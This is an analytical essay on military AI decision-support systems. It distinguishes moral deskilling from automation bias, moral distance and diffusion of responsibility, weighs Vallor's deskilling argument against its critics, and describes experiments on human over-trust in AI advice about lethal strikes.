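# Telling moral deskilling apart from automation bias, moral distance and diffusion of responsibility in automated warfare

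## The four problems and how they come to be confused

Armed forces increasingly use software to find, rank and assess targets. Such software is called a decision-support system when the decision to strike formally remains with a person. Some of these tools do one narrow job, such as the program described in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues), which draws a box around an object in a camera feed and labels it, for example as a vehicle. Others play a larger part in the decision. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) discusses an algorithm from the US military academy at West Point that ranks the members of a terrorist network by their value as targets. Critics of these systems, and of weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, have four main worries about the people involved: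 that people defer to the machine, that remoteness makes killing easier, that nobody ends up responsible, and that soldiers gradually lose the ability to judge when force is right. These are different problems, but they often appear in the same paragraph, and sometimes in the same sentence.

### One strike, four explanations

Suppose an officer in a headquarters approves or rejects targets that software nominates. The software nominates a house as an enemy command post. The officer looks at the entry on her screen and approves it within fifteen seconds. The target file contains a two-day-old report that a family has moved into the house. The strike kills the family.

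The officer may have trusted the software more than its record deserved, and so never looked at the report. Or she may have read it and expected people to die, but felt little because she knew them only as an address and a number. She may have thought the decision had more or less been made already by the software, the analysts who supplied its data and the commander who ordered its use. Or she may have understood the report about the family but failed to see that it was a reason to stop. Perhaps three years of approving nominations had weakened her ability to recognize such reasons, or perhaps she came to the unit straight from training and had never developed it.

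The system's log shows that the officer approved the strike fifteen seconds after it was nominated. All four explanations fit that log, alone or in any combination. If the file had held no report about a family, a fifth explanation would also fit, namely that the officer did nothing wrong because the information supported the strike but was false. An approval is wrongful if the officer should have refused the strike on the information available, so civilian deaths alone do not show that an approval was wrongful.

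### What each term means

**Automation bias** means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots use airline-style automation and studied the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Skitka's *Automation*, the final report on a series of experiments for NASA, distinguishes two such errors. People make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The officer's approval would be a commission error. If the software had failed to mark a clinic next door and she had overlooked it on the map, that would be an omission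 error.

Whether reliance on a system counts as automation bias depends partly on how reliable the system is, which people tend to forget. An officer who relies on a very accurate system, and checks it about as often as its record warrants, shows no automation bias even when the system is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an analysis of the research on over-reliance, reports the bias in experts as well as novices, so even an officer with excellent moral judgment can have it.

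**Moral distance** is weakened concern or restraint towards people because they are physically remote or appear only as data. The idea comes from writing on killing at a distance. The best-known example, Dave Grossman's *On Killing* (1995), argues that soldiers' resistance to killing weakens as range increases. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on soldiers who fight alongside autonomous machines, describes military technology as having moved combatants steadily further from their enemy. Software can add moral distance even when the target is nearby, since an officer in the next street may know the house only as a row in a table. Moral distance differs from automation bias because the officer can be right about all the facts, including how far to trust the software and that a family will probably die, and still give their deaths too little weight.

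**Diffusion of responsibility** covers two things that need separate names. Felt diffusion of responsibility is a person's reduced sense of being responsible when she shares a decision with other people or a machine. The idea comes from bystander research by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, who found in 1968 that people were less likely to help a stranger in an emergency when they believed that others could hear it too. A machine can take the place of the other bystanders. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024), a paper on bias in AI, observes that people who run AI systems can avoid guilt and regret by placing the moral burden on the program.

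A responsibility gap, by contrast, is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible, whatever anyone felt. The idea has its background in political theory, where Dennis Thompson described in 1980 the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that nobody can say who should answer for it. The officer may feel nothing about a death for which she is plainly answerable, or feel terrible about one that was nobody's fault. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of civilian harm by teams of humans and AI, warns that operators can also become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system over which they had little control.

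**Moral deskilling** is a lasting loss of moral skill, or a failure to acquire it, because machines or procedures have taken over the decisions that exercised it. Moral skill is the practised ability to notice what matters morally in a situation and judge what to do about it. The word "deskilling" entered the sociology of work through Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which described how managers separated the planning of work from its execution and so devalued craftsmen's skills. Vallor applied the idea to soldiers' judgments about force. When newcomers fail to acquire a skill because the machine did the work from the start, this is called never-skilling.

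An officer who can judge well but on one occasion does not bother to has not lost the skill. Vallor allows for this case when she follows Aristotle in separating skill from virtue, since someone may have practical moral knowledge and still be unreliable in acting on it. A run of bad decisions is therefore weak evidence of deskilling, because people can decide badly while still being able to decide well.

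If these definitions are right, the four problems should differ roughly as follows.

| Problem | What changes | In whom | How fast | What remains without the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The weight a person gives to the machine's output | Anyone who uses the output, expert or novice | Within a first session; it may grow as the machine succeeds | Little; ordinary judgment should return |
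| Moral distance | Concern and restraint towards the people at risk | Anyone who decides from far away or from data | From the first remote decision; it may harden with routine | Physical remoteness, if the person stays at the same desk |
| Felt diffusion of responsibility | The sense of being responsible | Each person who shares the decision | As soon as people share the decision | Whatever the person still shares with colleagues and superiors |
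| Moral deskilling | The ability to see and judge what matters morally | People who used to make the decisions, newcomers, and in time a whole profession | Months or years | The deficit, until practice rebuilds the skill |

The table has no row for the responsibility gap because the gap concerns who can fairly answer for a harm, rather than a change in any person. An inquiry settles that question by looking at what roles people had, what orders were given and who knew what.

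The entries are expectations, and the evidence behind them is uneven. The speed of automation bias has good support, since the students in Skitka's first experiment showed it within a single session of eight short trials. The timescale for moral deskilling is closer to an educated guess. The last column is the most useful for diagnosis because it suggests a removal test, which measures people's judgment without the machine to see whether a deficit disappears or remains. But switching off the targeting software does not bring the officer closer to the house or remove the commander above her, so a deficit that remains could be moral distance or a felt diffusion of responsibility. An investigator would have to rule those out before calling it a loss of skill.

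### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of human control use a second set of terms for the arrangement between person and machine. With a human in the loop, the system cannot strike until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, place both on a spectrum that ends with the human out of the loop. The officer in the invented case is in the loop, so if she had done nothing, the house would not have been struck, whereas the strike would have gone ahead if she had been on the loop.

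Writers do not use the terms consistently. Vallor's example of a human "on the loop" is a supervisor who must approve or reject each request from a cyber-defence system to launch a counterattack. By the definitions above, that supervisor is in the loop. Anyone comparing claims from different papers should check what the person could do, and how much time they had, before relying on the label.

People often propose a human in the loop as a safeguard. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, want a person to audit and correct the system's decisions. But this arrangement settles only who gives the final approval, not how much judgment goes into it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes military AI as pushing sensing, targeting and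 parts of judgment deeper into the system without replacing the human decision outright. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, go further and argue that current oversight meets the requirement in name while automation bias, bad incentives and opaque systems undermine it. The invented officer was in the loop throughout, and each of the four explanations still fits her.

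### Where the literature runs them together

The confusion is older than the debate about AI weapons. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported Skitka's findings on automation bias and, within a few sentences, turned to whether automation was deskilling air crews. Her experiments tested whether people used an aid badly while they had it, so they did not show whether people flew worse without it.

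A large recent example is *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026), which covers 937 papers. Its section on "Moral and Ethical Deskilling" lists automation bias, attentional capture and pressure to conform among the mechanisms that weaken ethical agency and accountability. An earlier section groups automation bias with "responsibility shifting" as ways in which people come to defer to algorithms. This is reasonable as a hypothesis about causes, but a reader judging the strength of the evidence for moral deskilling could mistakenly count every study of over-trust as part of it. The review gives little reason to do so, since it describes the work on moral deskilling as mostly conceptual and narrative, and only 21 of its 584 empirical papers concern AI at all.

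Papers on weapons can move between these problems even more quickly. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, builds on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Within two paragraphs, Güneysu moves from soldiers' excessive trust in autonomous weapons to soldiers who do not see themselves as personally responsible, and then to the remoteness of the battlefield, all in support of a thesis about moral deskilling. After quoting a report that officers spent about twenty seconds on each target, Güneysu finds early signs of deskilling among Israeli soldiers in Gaza, pointing to mockery of the dead and a lack of restraint. But automation bias would also produce fast approvals, as would an order to accept the software's list, and the quoted report says the army had given sweeping permission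 to accept it. Contempt for the dead may have come from moral distance or from hatred unrelated to software. Showing a loss of skill would require some measure of how well the same people, or people like them, judged before. Ringquist and Thompson, who also discuss Gaza and worry about deskilling, decline to say whether it happened there.

Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life*, a report from a conference in Vienna in April 2024, quotes Neil Renic of the Centre for Military Studies as saying that people within systems of intensified violence "lose or surrender their capacity to self-reflect". The two verbs describe different problems. Someone who has surrendered a capacity to a machine may be able to take it back the next day, while someone who has lost it would need at least a good deal of practice to regain it.

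Even careful writers can confuse these problems, as Dobos and colleagues show. Their introduction separates a "responsibility gap" from "longer-term disquiet" about deskilling. But they use "responsibility gap" to mean that soldiers who can blame their technological aides will take less care. That is a claim about motivation, so it belongs with felt diffusion of responsibility. Their section on the pessimistic view then discusses automation bias, "moral buffering" (the habit of leaning on a machine to escape guilt) and deskilling in turn, all under the heading of over-reliance. The Australian Army's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* presents "Over-Reliance and Moral Deskilling" as a single ethical risk in a chapter heading.

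Vallor's paper, which most of these texts cite or echo, separates the problems more strictly than its successors do. She says that her concern differs from accountability and "moral disengagement", which other authors had already raised. In the cyber-defence example, she explicitly sets automation bias aside and asks how the supervisor could ever become qualified to overrule a system in a profession where people no longer make such decisions themselves. That question would remain even if the supervisor were perfectly sceptical of the machine.

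The problems are confused partly because they probably contribute to one another. In Skitka's first experiment, participants who said that the automated aid let them off-load responsibility also made more errors of both kinds, although the correlation does not show which came first. Ringquist and Thompson argue that commanders who repeatedly defer to AI get out of the habit of deliberating, which would make automation bias one cause of moral deskilling. But an officer who defers to a system exactly as much as its reliability warrants, and so shows no bias, can still lose her skill because she no longer practises it. Ringquist and Thompson likewise say that AI may deskill its users even where it improves accuracy.

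### Why it matters which one is present

Suppose the commander of the invented unit switches off the software because he thinks his officers trust it too much. If automation bias was the problem, their decisions should improve that day. If the officers have lost the skill of judging targets, or never had it, they will still decide badly, now without whatever help the software gave. If the commander instead blames a lack of skill and sends everyone on a course in moral judgment, he may be no better off, because experts show automation bias too. Photographs of the people who live near a target might reduce moral distance, but officers will not learn from them that the software is often wrong. Naming one person as accountable for each strike may close a responsibility gap without teaching that person anything. A remedy can also fix only part of the problem it is meant for. When Skitka taught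 people about both kinds of automation error, they made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors.

The four problems can be roughly sorted by time and type, though the sorting has several exceptions. Generally, automation bias and moral distance affect a decision immediately, diffusion of responsibility concerns who gets the blame, and moral deskilling is a loss that builds up over years. However, an officer who feels that responsibility is shared can act differently before there is any harm to blame on anyone. Trust in a machine may grow over a long run of successes and become a habit. Moral distance may also become habitual through routine, so that an officer's restraint stays low even after she moves from working at a screen to working on the street. Her condition is then hard to distinguish from a loss of moral skill. Never-skilling fits the long-run category poorly, since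 a new officer can have the deficit on her first day. Testing the categories would require removing the machine, the distance and the shared decision one at a time and observing what people do, which hardly anyone has yet done for military judgment.

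## Stating the deskilling claim: which skill is lost, and by whom

Before anyone can test for moral deskilling, they have to decide what exactly the claim is. In her 2013 paper, Vallor makes a general argument about the military profession. She does not number her steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers cannot have military virtues such as courage, honour and compassion without moral skill.
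2. People acquire moral skill only by making moral decisions repeatedly, learning from their successes and mistakes, and taking correction from people who already have the skill.
3. Automated systems take over decisions about whom to attack, when and with how much force, or leave people with so small a part in them that it no longer counts as practice.
4. So, unless soldiers get the practice somewhere else, their moral skill will decline, and military virtue will decline with it.
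5. Keeping a human on the loop does not prevent this, because supervising a machine's decisions exercises much less skill than making them.

The "unless" in step 4 matters because Vallor is warning of a possibility. She calls it an empirical question whether a given technology deskills its users, and notes that computers had so far seemed to raise workers' skills about as much as they lowered them. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2015) says new technology could also improve people's moral skills, though Vallor thinks little of this potential has yet been realized.

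Step 3 is the one most likely to hold in some units and fail in others. Vallor has in mind supervisors who get a fraction of a second to veto an attack, or who watch dozens or hundreds of drones at once. She suspects they will have less freedom to decide than air traffic controllers do. An officer with fifteen seconds per target is not much better off, but one with two hours and the full intelligence file may get a good deal of practice.

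Vallor argues that automation can deprive soldiers of moral skill even if combat never gave them time for moral reflection, because a good snap decision also depends on skill. Someone with long practice can see the right course quickly, without working through principles. She concedes that not every commander has this ability, but thinks moral catastrophe becomes much more likely if nobody in the chain of command has it, because even sound rules of engagement need someone who can apply them well.

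### The supervisor argument

Vallor's question about the cyber-defence supervisor rests on her argument that a person must have practised making decisions of the same or a similar kind to be fit to overrule one. Nobody can get that practice, she argues, once the machine makes all such decisions.

The supervisor argument applies only weakly to the first people to hold the job. An officer who chose targets by hand for ten years before the software arrived already has the practice that her replacement, who has only ever supervised, lacks. The argument therefore mainly predicts never-skilling, in which people never acquire the skill at all. A unit could seem to have the skill until its experienced officers retire, and testing only those officers would miss the problem.

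One might object that people can judge well what they cannot do themselves, as a restaurant critic need not be able to cook. Vallor could answer that the critic has spent years tasting food, which is the skill the job requires, and that the corresponding skill in targeting is judging whether a strike is right. But if judging is the skill, then reviewing a machine's nominations can be practice, provided that the officer has time to form her own opinion and later finds out whether she was right. Approving a target in fifteen seconds and never hearing of it again meets neither condition. So whether supervision deskills people seems to depend on time and feedback.

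Vallor's 2015 paper goes further and requires the supervisor to have more experience and practical wisdom than whatever she supervises (quoted in Hovd 2023, *Tools of war and virtue*). That seems too strong. A nurse can rightly stop a surgeon who is about to operate on the wrong leg, and a second checker is useful whenever her mistakes differ from the first checker's, even if she makes more of them. The 2013 version, which requires only practice at similar decisions, is more plausible and easier to test.

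### A loss even if the machines do better

Vallor thinks that losing moral skill would be bad even if machines made better decisions than soldiers do. For the sake of argument, she grants the roboticist Ron Arkin's most optimistic forecasts, in which robots decide when to use lethal force and make fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers. She accepts that any fall in civilian deaths would count in favour of using the robots. But people regret the loss of craft skills even when factories make perfectly good furniture, and she thinks moral skill has far more value in itself than any craft. She also believes that the public's idea of soldiers as honourable professionals depends on moral skill. That idea restrains soldiers in war and lets civilians welcome them home afterwards, and she contrasts the reception of American veterans of the Second World War with that of Vietnam veterans.

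Hovd disagrees. He sees little wrong with moral knowledge moving from soldiers into the design of machines and institutions, as long as the institution as a whole does not lose it. No experiment could resolve this, because they differ about what is worth keeping. Whichever is right, a fall in civilian deaths would not show that officers had kept their skill.

Vallor allows that armies could also cause this loss without machines, by giving officers legalistic templates and decision trees that spare them the work of moral reasoning. New software may well arrive along with new procedures, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the loss. If officers still judge badly after the commander switches off the software, but keep filling in the same forms, the forms may be the cause.

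### Is military virtue a kind of its own?

Hovd's main objection is that Vallor has to treat military virtue as *sui generis*, with little in common with civilian virtue. If military courage and compassion are just courage and compassion exercised in war, a reasonably good person who joins a targeting unit already has most of what she needs. She must learn about weapons, sensors and the law, but does not have to relearn right from wrong. Hovd thinks treating military virtue as distinct in this way has two unacceptable consequences.

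The first objection is that it would undermine civilian control. If only people with experience of war can judge how soldiers conduct it, the US Congress is no better placed to oversee the military than an inexperienced supervisor is to oversee an army of robots. Vallor could reply that Congress has its authority because voters elected it, and it can call on experts, whereas the supervisor's only job is to catch bad strikes, which she can't do if she cannot recognize one. But Vallor invites the objection when she writes that a supervisor needs greater experience to be a "legitimate authority".

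Hovd also argues that Vallor's view would leave most soldiers with no military virtue, because they see too little combat to form moral habits from it, and that their training must build on character they already had. This objection is stronger against the 2015 paper, where Vallor writes that soldiers can acquire virtue only in real war and not in a classroom or simulator. In 2013 she doubted that simulators carry enough moral weight but did not rule them out. She asked only for practice of a similar kind, which leaves room for exercises and other training. Olsthoorn observes that many military educators are drawn to the idea that people can acquire virtues through training and practice.

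The objection also fits infantry better than targeting staff. Many infantry soldiers may face a hard choice about killing only a few times in their careers, whereas an officer who reviews targets may face several in one shift, so she has plenty of practice that automation could take away. Hovd's point stands for the infantry, and anyone who claims that these soldiers have lost the skill should first show that they used to have it.

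Hovd then takes up a case that Vallor has used as a model of military virtue. In the My Lai massacre of 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My. Hugh Thompson, an army helicopter pilot, realized what was happening and landed his aircraft between fleeing villagers and the advancing troops. Hovd points out that Thompson grew up in Georgia in a family that valued discipline and integrity and denounced the racism around them, and that he had been a Boy Scout and active in the Episcopal church. Hovd suggests that someone with that background could supervise autonomous weapons well without long experience of war.

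One biography cannot show much about where moral skill comes from. Some of the killers presumably had churches and decent families too. The case is also a poor guide to targeting, because stopping the massacre took courage, but recognizing it as one took no special expertise. The same is true of another story Hovd tells, from the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre. In Afghanistan in 2004, a girl of five or six pretended to herd goats while she scouted for the Taliban near Scharre's sniper team. By Scharre's account, the laws of war allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody even raised the idea afterwards.

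Both stories suggest that ordinary decency is enough in clear cases. In a harder case, an officer has to decide whether destroying a command post is worth the probable deaths of a family next door. She needs some idea of how far the blast will reach, how much the enemy depends on the post and whether waiting until morning would spare the family. Decency will make her want to know these things, but decency alone is not enough to find the answers or weigh them.

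Hovd should therefore expect that a decent recruit with some technical instruction will soon judge difficult strikes nearly as well as an experienced officer, while Vallor should expect the recruit to do noticeably worse until she has had a lot of practice. Neither offers evidence from such a comparison, so for now choosing between them depends on which account of moral learning seems more plausible. Which of them is right may well depend on how difficult the case is.

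### A loss in the institution

Hovd keeps the word "deskilling" but looks for the loss in the institution instead of the individual soldier. He argues that a skill depends on a person's surroundings as well as on the person. In 1951 and again in 1964, the American professional basketball league widened the lane in front of the basket, which made very tall players less dominant. They could still do everything they had done before, but it no longer made them as good at the game.

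Soldiers, too, act in surroundings that other people have arranged. The institution gives each of them a role, a set of rules and a limited view of what everyone else is doing. Hovd draws on extended cognition, the view held by some philosophers of mind that a notebook, or even a legal system, can be part of how a person thinks. He suggests that a military is a tool of this sort, which individuals use to reason about what they do together. If technology changes what the institution can do, people whose characters have not changed may no longer understand the moral significance of their part in it.

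Hovd's main worry is scale. Drones reduced the money, personnel and political risk involved in air strikes, and the United States came to use them on a larger scale. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the practice partly by arguing that nothing about the technology itself violated the laws of war. Hovd objects that looking at the technology alone hides the effect of many strikes on the people who live beneath the drones.

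This could happen without any individual judging badly. In an invented example, 200 officers each approve one strike. Each strike will probably kill one civilian, and each officer is right to think the target important enough. Together they have accepted about 200 civilian deaths, and it may be nobody's job to ask whether the campaign as a whole justifies them. An investigator who tested the officers one at a time would find nothing wrong. Hovd therefore expects to find deskilling among military leaders sooner than among ordinary operators.

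This is a serious problem, but it is probably not deskilling. An institution that has never run a campaign of that size never had the ability to judge one, so it cannot have lost it. The officers in the example still make all the decisions, so no machine has taken over that work. More practice at judging single strikes would not help them. The institution lacks someone who can see the total and has the authority to act on it.

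An institution could still lose moral skill in the stricter sense. Suppose a headquarters has a staff section that reviews the combined harm from its strikes, and the commander disbands it because software now produces the figures. Even if every remaining officer were as capable as before, the headquarters would have lost people who knew how to interpret those figures and when to object. To show this loss, an investigator would need to compare what the headquarters noticed and acted on before and after the change.

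### Whether "deskilling" is the right word

In *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, Guha and Galliott (2023) think the question is critically important but badly framed. They argue that deskilling may be the wrong tool for analysing it, that writers confuse the "warrior" with the "soldier", and that the usual picture of autonomous weapons is highly speculative.

Hovd reads Braverman as describing a struggle for power at work, in which the knowledge used in production could grow even as most workers' command of it shrank. Vallor worries mainly that the skill itself will disappear, whoever controls the work, which is one reason why his concept of deskilling might not fit her argument. But she could give up Braverman without weakening that argument. Green's *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, for example, defines moral deskilling only by lack of experience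 and practice, with no theory of labour and capital.

Moral skill is harder to measure than a machinist's skill, because anyone can check whether a part fits, but reasonable people disagree about whether a strike was justified. It is probably best to start with uncontroversial cases. People may disagree about how many deaths a command post is worth, but hardly anyone would deny that an officer should notice a report that a family has moved in.

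The distinction between warriors and soldiers affects which skills can be lost. People tend to imagine a warrior as someone who proves his character by facing danger, and a soldier as a member of a disciplined organization. An officer at a desk never had a warrior's practice at facing danger, with or without software, so automation has not taken physical courage from her. But she can have, and lose, the skill of using force carefully and within the law.

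The charge of speculation was fair against the robots that Vallor imagined in 2013, which judge the use of force better than any human. It is much weaker against software that ranks targets for a person to approve, because armies already use such software. Güneysu, who restates Vallor's argument and defends it against Guha and Galliott, replies differently, arguing that researchers have documented deskilling in other occupations, such as nursing, so we should expect it in armies too. That is a good reason to look for it there, but evidence that nurses lost technical skills does not show that soldiers are losing moral ones.

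Güneysu's restatement also makes overconfidence in the machine one of the causes of the decline. Vallor's version does not depend on overconfidence, so evidence that officers trust their software about as much as they should would weaken his explanation but not hers.

### Drone pilots

Some of the most direct replies to Vallor come from writing about drones. Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that pilots far from the battlefield are less likely to let pain, fear or anger distort their judgment, and that they gain prudence (practical wisdom) through experience of making decisions. They may have less physical courage than front-line troops, but Biggar concludes that they are "differently skilled, not de-skilled". Güneysu replies that having different skills can mean having lesser ones. That is possible, but it would need evidence for each job.

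A better answer for Vallor is that Biggar's pilots still make the decisions. They use a camera to see the people they may kill, and they repeatedly decide whether to strike, which is the practice she wants soldiers to keep. Their example gives no reason to expect prudence from an officer who spends her days approving entries in a table, and Biggar himself warns against moving people into roles that require virtues they have not cultivated.

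Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, claim that the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine "has clearly demonstrated" the continuing importance of military virtues. Their evidence is one incident from 2023. Ukrainian drones had been hunting a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, through his trenches when he came out, raised his hands and pleaded with the pilots to spare him. The pilots suspected a trap but hesitated to strike. Officers of the 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred and ordered his capture, and he followed directions to the Ukrainian positions. The pilot who first made contact said he had felt sorry for Anitin, although Anitin had killed Ukrainian soldiers.

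The story is a good reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, one of the paper's main targets. Sparrow doubted that a drone's sensors and screens could convey enough of a person's humanity to make genuine mercy possible, and in this case they evidently did. It is much weaker evidence about deskilling, because people made every important decision in the incident and took time to discuss it. Rebera and Wood also note that Ukrainian pilots work near the front and in almost constant danger, so these pilots may have learned restraint in ways that staff at a distant headquarters cannot. Newspapers are also more likely to hear of a surrender that succeeded than of one that ended in a strike.

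Rebera and Wood's general argument is stronger than their example. Soldiers who fight from safety usually have more time and less stress, so they can better think through a moral problem, and Rebera and Wood conclude that we should expect more of them. This is persuasive when soldiers do have that time. But Vallor complains that automation shortens the time for each decision, and a commander can easily use the hours saved by fighting at a distance to work through more targets.

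Rebera and Wood also reject a proposal by Marcus Schulzke, who thinks armies should govern remote pilots mainly by rules because these pilots have time to interpret them. They reply that interpreting rules well itself takes practical wisdom. If they are right, an army that adopted Schulzke's proposal too mechanically might produce the same loss that Vallor feared templates would cause.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) recommends the user's own judgment and character as a safeguard when nobody can see how an AI system reaches its results. This safeguard works only if users have good judgment, and if Vallor is right, using such systems may be a poor way to acquire it.

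### What a testable claim must specify

To test the claim that "the software is deskilling our officers", an investigator needs to know which skill is meant, who has lost it or failed to gain it, compared with whom, and over what period.

The skill could be noticing, judging or being moved to act. An officer notices when she sees that the report about the family matters, and she judges when she weighs their lives against the value of the command post. She is moved to act when she refuses the strike despite her commander's impatience. Vallor separates skill from virtue, so she can say that a failure to act leaves the skill intact. Hovd doubts that skill and virtue separate so neatly, since for Aristotle a person's virtues shape what she notices as well as what she wants. An officer who stops caring about civilians may in time stop noticing them. Measuring all three is safer than assuming that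 one is a reliable sign of the others.

The deskilled party could be a veteran, a newcomer or an institution, and each calls for a different comparison. An investigator can compare a veteran with her own earlier performance. A newcomer has no earlier performance, so she has to be compared with newcomers who trained without the software. For an institution, the investigator would check whether its reviews and reporting still catch what they used to.

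The baseline for a deskilling claim has to be how real people judged before the machine was introduced, or how similar people judge now without it. Comparing today's officers with an ideal officer will always show a deficit. Soldiers sometimes judged badly without targeting software, as in the massacre at My Lai.

The period covers both how long people used the system and how long the deficit lasts. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgment as a finite resource. If that is right, an officer may judge badly at the end of a long shift but be perfectly capable the next morning, and a deficit that disappears with sleep is not deskilling.

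Most of the claims discussed so far leave at least one of these unclear:

| Claim | Skill | Bearer | Baseline | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallor's general argument | Mainly judging when and how to use force | The military profession | Soldiers who made these decisions themselves | Not stated |
| Vallor's supervisor argument | Judging when to overrule the machine | Newcomers who have only supervised | People who have made similar decisions | Until practised supervisors leave |
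| Hovd's alternative | Noticing what many separate actions amount to | The institution, especially its leaders | The institution before its actions grew in scale | As the scale grows |
| Güneysu on Gaza | Restraint and respect for the dead | Israeli soldiers | No measured baseline | Not stated |

A fully specified claim might be that officers who have spent two years approving targets nominated by software, at under a minute each, overlook more reasons to refuse a strike than officers with the same length of service who assembled their own target files. It would add that the difference appears when both groups are rested and working without the software, and that it persists a month later. Evidence for this would support a claim about veterans' ability to notice such reasons. It would not show whether veterans weigh those reasons any worse once someone points them out, or whether recruits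 who start with the software ever learn to notice them.

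## Checking whether the machine's advice swayed the decision

Automation bias is the quickest of the four problems to test for, because people show it while using the machine. Investigators can ask an officer for a judgment, show her the software's recommendation and ask her again. If they know which recommendations are wrong, they can count how often she switches from a correct answer to a wrong one.

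### The before-and-after test

Suppose investigators collect 100 old target files and now know whether the building in each one was a command post. They ask an officer to judge each file. She answers, sees what the software concluded, and answers again. The informative files are those on which she and the software initially disagree. If she switches from a right answer to a wrong one, she has made a commission error. If she keeps a wrong answer when the software was right, she may have the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, giving a machine less weight than its record deserves.

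Even an unbiased officer will make some commission errors. Suppose the officer alone is right about 70 files in 100, the software is right about 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 34 files, and the software will be right about 27 of those. Unless she has a special reason to trust herself on a particular file, her best policy is to switch to the software's answer every time, and she will make seven commission errors without any bias. If the software is right only half the time, they will disagree about 50 files and she will be right about 35 of them, so switching every time would be a serious mistake.

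This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Mistaking a family home for a command post is usually worse than the reverse, so an officer can reasonably refuse a strike even when the software is probably right. The calculation also uses the software's true record, which she may not know. If her commander has told her that a poor system is excellent, she will give it too much weight, but she needs to be told the system's true accuracy, not trained to be more sceptical. The investigators must plant enough wrong recommendations to have cases to count, but not so many that they are in effect testing her with a worse system.

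The same procedure misses omission errors, because officers have no advice to accept or reject when the software flags nothing. To find these errors, investigators could give one group of officers maps on which the software has marked every clinic except one, give another group the same maps unmarked, and compare how many in each group find that clinic. None of the military experiments described below measured omission errors, so they cover only one of the two types of error in automation bias.

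An officer can also follow bad advice in two ways, and the test should distinguish them. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call it weak automation bias when someone does not look at easily accessible evidence that contradicts the machine, and strong automation bias when she looks at it and follows the machine anyway. The officer who approved the strike on the house showed the weak form if she never opened the report about the family, and the strong form if she read it and assumed the software was right. A record of which documents she opened would help to tell these apart. They also argue that an error counts as automation bias only if such evidence was available and the person had time to check it. They make the point about time when discussing Lavender, an Israeli targeting system.

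The before-and-after test may understate how much an officer defers to targeting software on an ordinary day. Asking for a first judgment makes her think before she sees the advice, whereas she usually learns of a building only because the software has nominated it. Comparing a group that gets the advice with one that doesn't avoids this problem. In a 1992 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. Some used an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them complied. Of the pilots who used a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. Because people also make such mistakes without automation, only the difference between the two rates is evidence of automation bias.

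### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran the before-and-after test with advice that was designed to be worthless. Each participant completed a simulated drone mission over 12 destinations. At each destination, they saw eight grey aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed in half the trials, regardless of who was right.

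The researchers wanted participants to take the task seriously, so they showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
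| Reversed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Participants in both experiments kept their answer about 98% of the time or more when the robot agreed. When it disagreed, they would have been much more accurate if they had ignored it, and the online group's final answers were less accurate than random guessing.

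The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, people deferred about as much to a projection on a screen as to a life-sized robot in the room. Online, they reversed 67.9% of their identifications when the adviser was a talking humanoid and 65.1% when it was a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box. Their view of its abilities mattered more, and participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to defer to it. On average, the online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

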